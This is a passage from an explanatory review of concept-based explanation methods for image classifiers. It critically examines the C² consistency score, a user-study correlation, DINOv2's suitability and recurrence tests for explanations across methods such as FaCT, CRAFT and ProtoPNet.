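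The comparison with CRAFT is less fair. CRAFT's network differs from FaCT's, and its heatmaps are enlarged from a coarse grid, so blur could lower the score of a good concept. The score also subtracts a baseline, which averages about 0.40 for CRAFT, so a perfect CRAFT concept could score only about 0.60 on average, while a perfect FaCT concept could score nearly 1.

Suppose a CRAFT concept has a consistency of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.40, while a FaCT concept has a consistency of 0.45 and a baseline of 0. Subtracting the baselines gives C² scores of 0.35 and 0.45, so the FaCT concept does better. But the highest possible scores are 0.60 for the CRAFT concept and 1.00 for the FaCT concept, so the CRAFT concept reaches 58% of its maximum and the FaCT concept 45%. A score based on these percentages would reverse the order.

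The baseline depends on how a method searches for concepts, so identical concepts from different methods can get different C² scores. Some of FaCT's concepts are active for only one or two classes, such as one for fox heads. A FaCT concept that was active only for school buses and highlighted random parts of the photographs would have a consistency of about 0.40 and almost the same C² score, which is higher than FaCT's average of 0.37. An identical concept from CRAFT would have a C² score of about zero. Part of FaCT's lead over CRAFT could therefore come from concepts that respond to a class without picking out any particular feature of it.

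The same effect could explain some of FaCT's gain over B-cos channels if its concepts are active for fewer classes than the channels are. Subtracting a baseline computed from the same mix of classes that activates each concept would settle both questions.

### Whether C² matches human judgement

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared C² with ratings from the 38 volunteers in their user study. For each volunteer, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and the C² scores of the late-layer concepts they had seen. The correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20.

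This is good evidence that C² is related to what people notice, but it doesn't show that C² measures consistency specifically. Volunteers gave each concept a single rating for how "interpretable and consistent" it was, so someone might give a low rating to a set of images with an obvious common texture because the texture has no name. A better test would be to ask people only whether the highlighted regions show the same thing.

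There are fewer independent observations than there seem to be, because the volunteers were divided into ten groups and everyone in a group saw the same examples. If the late-layer examples included the B-cos channels, which had much lower C² scores and ratings than FaCT's concepts, the difference between the two kinds of concept could by itself produce much of the correlation. The comparison also left out the early layers, where concepts tend to be colours, curves and simple patterns.

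DINOv2 may be least suitable for concepts such as color, which very different objects can share. It might give a yellow taxi and a yellow flower quite different vectors because they are different objects, so a concept that reliably detected yellow would get a low consistency score. It could also give similar vectors to two regions because they belong to similar objects, even though the network being explained responds to a different feature in each. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of DINOv2 for different kinds of concept need further study. Repeating the comparison with another network instead of DINOv2 would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

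The same researchers designed both C² and FaCT, the method that scored best on it. They say they chose their autoencoders by other criteria, so there is no sign that they tuned FaCT to C². But they also chose the baseline, the refinement of DINOv2's vectors and the share of images to include. Tests by other groups would make the result more convincing, especially for CRAFT.

### Whether the same explanations recur

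Users may also want to know whether an explanation based on one set of photographs holds for another. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this with concepts named by single words, such as "taxi" or "sea". They took a vector for each word from CLIP and used linear maps to translate between CLIP's activations and those of the network they were explaining.

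The explanations are small sets of concepts, of two kinds. The first kind is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that the network gives the same answer when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. The second kind is a set whose erasure changes the answer. With one of the erasure methods, "taxi" alone was sufficient for 86% of the car photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly.

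Canizales and colleagues tested whether explanations recur by randomly splitting photographs with the same kind of outcome, such as correctly recognised cars, into two sets. They listed the most frequent explanations in each set, up to five, and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three explanations contain seven different ones, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

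They report that the most frequent explanations recurred in most cases, although the overlap was zero for some combinations of model, outcome and method. Longer explanations recurred less often, partly because two sets that differ by one concept count as completely different.

Canizales and colleagues argue that such overlap is very unlikely to occur by chance, since there are thousands of possible explanations. But the explanations aren't equally common. A few apply to most of the photographs, and many apply to only a handful. An explanation that covers 86% of the photographs will almost certainly be near the top of both lists after a random split. The test usefully confirms that the explanations aren't peculiar to a few images, but the number of possible explanations is a poor guide to how surprising the overlap is.

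A concept can also recur without being consistent. The vector for "taxi" is fixed before the photographs are divided, so both sets use the same concept. If that vector responded to taxis in some photographs and to road signs in others, it could still appear at the top of both lists. The names are sometimes doubtful too. When CLIP itself classified satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most common explanations for images of annual crops.

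### The evidence for each method

None of these studies scored **TCAV**. The closest substitute is the accuracy of the linear classifier on new images, which can be high even if the direction mixes the concept with a related one.

The evidence for ACE and ICE comes from odd-one-out and matching tests with people. Both tests used examples chosen to represent a concept well, so they don't show how consistent the concept is in ordinary photographs. CRAFT has a C² result, but the uneven baseline makes the gap between it and FaCT uncertain. Tan and colleagues' part scores show that directions based on NMF can pick out the same bird part across photographs of one species, but because of the final adjustment to those directions, the result doesn't apply directly to ICE or CRAFT.

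ProtoPNet has the clearest negative result. On every network, most of its prototypes failed the part test, and more than a quarter still failed in the best later versions. Some of those prototypes may follow a real feature that isn't on the list of parts, but no C² score is available to check this.

Neither score is available for **concept bottleneck models**. Accurate concept predictions don't show that a concept is the same from image to image, because a model can infer a bird's attributes from its species. The nearest equivalent to the part test is Aysel and colleagues' heatmap test, in which a post-hoc bottleneck did little better than chance.

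**Sparse autoencoders** on ordinary image networks have MonoSemanticity scores but no C² scores. FaCT's results are the closest substitute, but they come from B-cos networks and autoencoders without constant terms, so other autoencoders could score higher or lower.

FaCT has the best C² scores, but these scores and the volunteers' ratings cover only the images that activate each concept most strongly. A concept may also contribute to a prediction when its activation is much weaker, and nobody has measured whether it still represents the same thing in those images.
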